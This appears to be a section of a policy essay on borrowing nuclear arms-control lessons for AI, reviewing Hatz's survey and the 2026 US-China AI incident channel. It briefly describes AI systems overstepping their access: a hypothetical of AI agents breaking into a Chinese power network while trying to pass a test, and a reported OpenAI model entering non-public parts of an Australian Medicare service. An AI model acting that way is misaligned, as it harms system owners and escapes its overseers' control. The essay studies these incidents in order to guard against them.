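Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. Critics of such borrowing point out that AI is a general-purpose technology, that it is hard to detect, that private companies build it, and that it develops fast and unpredictably. These differences damage some nuclear ideas more than others:

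| Difference | Idea it weakens | Idea that may survive |
|---|---|---|
| AI has uses across the economy | Limits on the whole technology | Limits on one use, such as ordering a nuclear launch |
| AI is digital and hard to detect | Counting weapons by satellite | Tracking the advanced chips that AI needs |
| Companies build it | Agreements that bind only armed forces | Incident notices, if companies must report to governments |
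| It changes quickly | Treaties that list particular systems | A permanent channel that can carry any message |

Hatz argues that the nuclear analogy is useful in three ways, even where the two technologies differ. It supplies concepts, such as the deterrence theory behind mutual assured AI malfunction. It also shows which approaches have failed. In 1946, the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan, which the Soviet Union rejected as an attempt to preserve American dominance. One study in the review concludes that rivals will not accept an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead. Finally, the analogy makes ambitious proposals respectable, because between 1944 and 1951 governments seriously discussed giving up national control of the bomb.

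This is a reasonable defence of limited borrowing, although a nuclear precedent can also make a bad proposal seem respectable. The review can't show how often the analogy misleads people, because Hatz selected works that set out to learn from the nuclear case and so was unlikely to include scholars who had found it useless.

Khlaaf and West object most sharply to the comparison, calling the parallel between nuclear proliferation and AI largely unfounded, partly because AI is not itself a weapon. They also argue that talk of an arms race gives companies and the military an excuse to lower safety standards. But they want engineers to keep the risk analysis methods developed around nuclear power, so their objection is to which part of nuclear history people borrow.

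Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, defend the comparison with arms control. They accept that companies lead AI development, that AI is digital and that it changes faster than negotiators can work, but they value the nuclear case as the longest record of hostile great powers building agreements they could verify. They go too far when they write that arms control has "demonstrably decreased" the likelihood of armed conflict, since nobody has found a way to demonstrate this for nuclear war. They more modestly suggest starting with confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness without requiring agreed limits.

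Gavin's warning about strategic stability also applies to AI. In *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, he points out that stability between the superpowers conflicted with stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. To persuade West Germany not to build nuclear weapons, the United States had to promise to defend it, and that promise was more believable if the Americans kept a nuclear advantage over the Soviet Union. An AI agreement between the United States and China could create a similar problem by leading their allies to develop advanced systems of their own. Gavin also extends to AI his view that political disputes matter more than weapons.

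We should expect slightly more from social science because these concepts already exist. AI researchers can start from sixty years of argument about mutual fear, and can avoid the earlier mistake of using "stability" without defining it.

### A crisis channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have already borrowed one idea from nuclear diplomacy, a channel between rival governments. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to hold new talks on AI safety, as Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. On 20 September, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York. The proposal left out American restrictions on chip exports, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. On 25 and 26 September, both governments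 announced that they would create a channel.

The two governments agreed in principle less than a week after the September proposal and about four months after the May summit, far faster than the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on the hotline. Keeping chips out of the agreement probably helped, since the Soviet Union had delayed the hotline by refusing to separate it from general disarmament. We can't tell from the timing alone whether the July attack on Hugging Face made the two governments more willing to agree.

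The announcements left most of the details open. The White House statement refers to "SI incidents", using President Trump's preferred term "super intelligence", while the Chinese one refers to "AI incidents" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that by 17 November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents they would report or what should happen after an alert. They had planned another round of talks for that month but had not announced a date. Trump and President Xi Jinping were friendly when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but their disputes over AI chips remained (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

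The missing details matter because, as Dulles warned in 1958, one side might mistake a precaution or a fault for an attack. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns that without shared criteria, a government could misread a technical failure as an attack. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power network while trying to pass a test, the Chinese government would have to decide within hours whether to believe that nobody had ordered it.

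In October Senator Maria Cantwell proposed a secure line with China, modelled on the Washington–Moscow hotline, for use if a major AI malfunction or loss of control threatened either country (IANS, *US senator proposes AI crisis hotline with China*, 2026). The nuclear risk reduction centres may be a better model. Their staff exchange routine notices every day, so an unusual message reaches people who know the system and one another. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) similarly argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing "need a habit of talking".

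Governments must also learn of an incident before they can report it. An OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service in June 2026, and the Australian government heard about it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). During the Cold War, the armed forces that caused a false alarm usually belonged to the government that had to explain it. An AI channel needs a rule requiring companies to tell their own government first, within hours.

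The two governments reached the September agreement quickly, which gives us more reason to expect that governments will adopt simple measures against accidents. It is weaker evidence that the channel will work, because that depends on reporting rules the two governments have yet to publish. Social scientists could help with these rules by running exercises in which officials from both countries receive ambiguous alerts, and measuring how often the officials mistake an accident for an attack.
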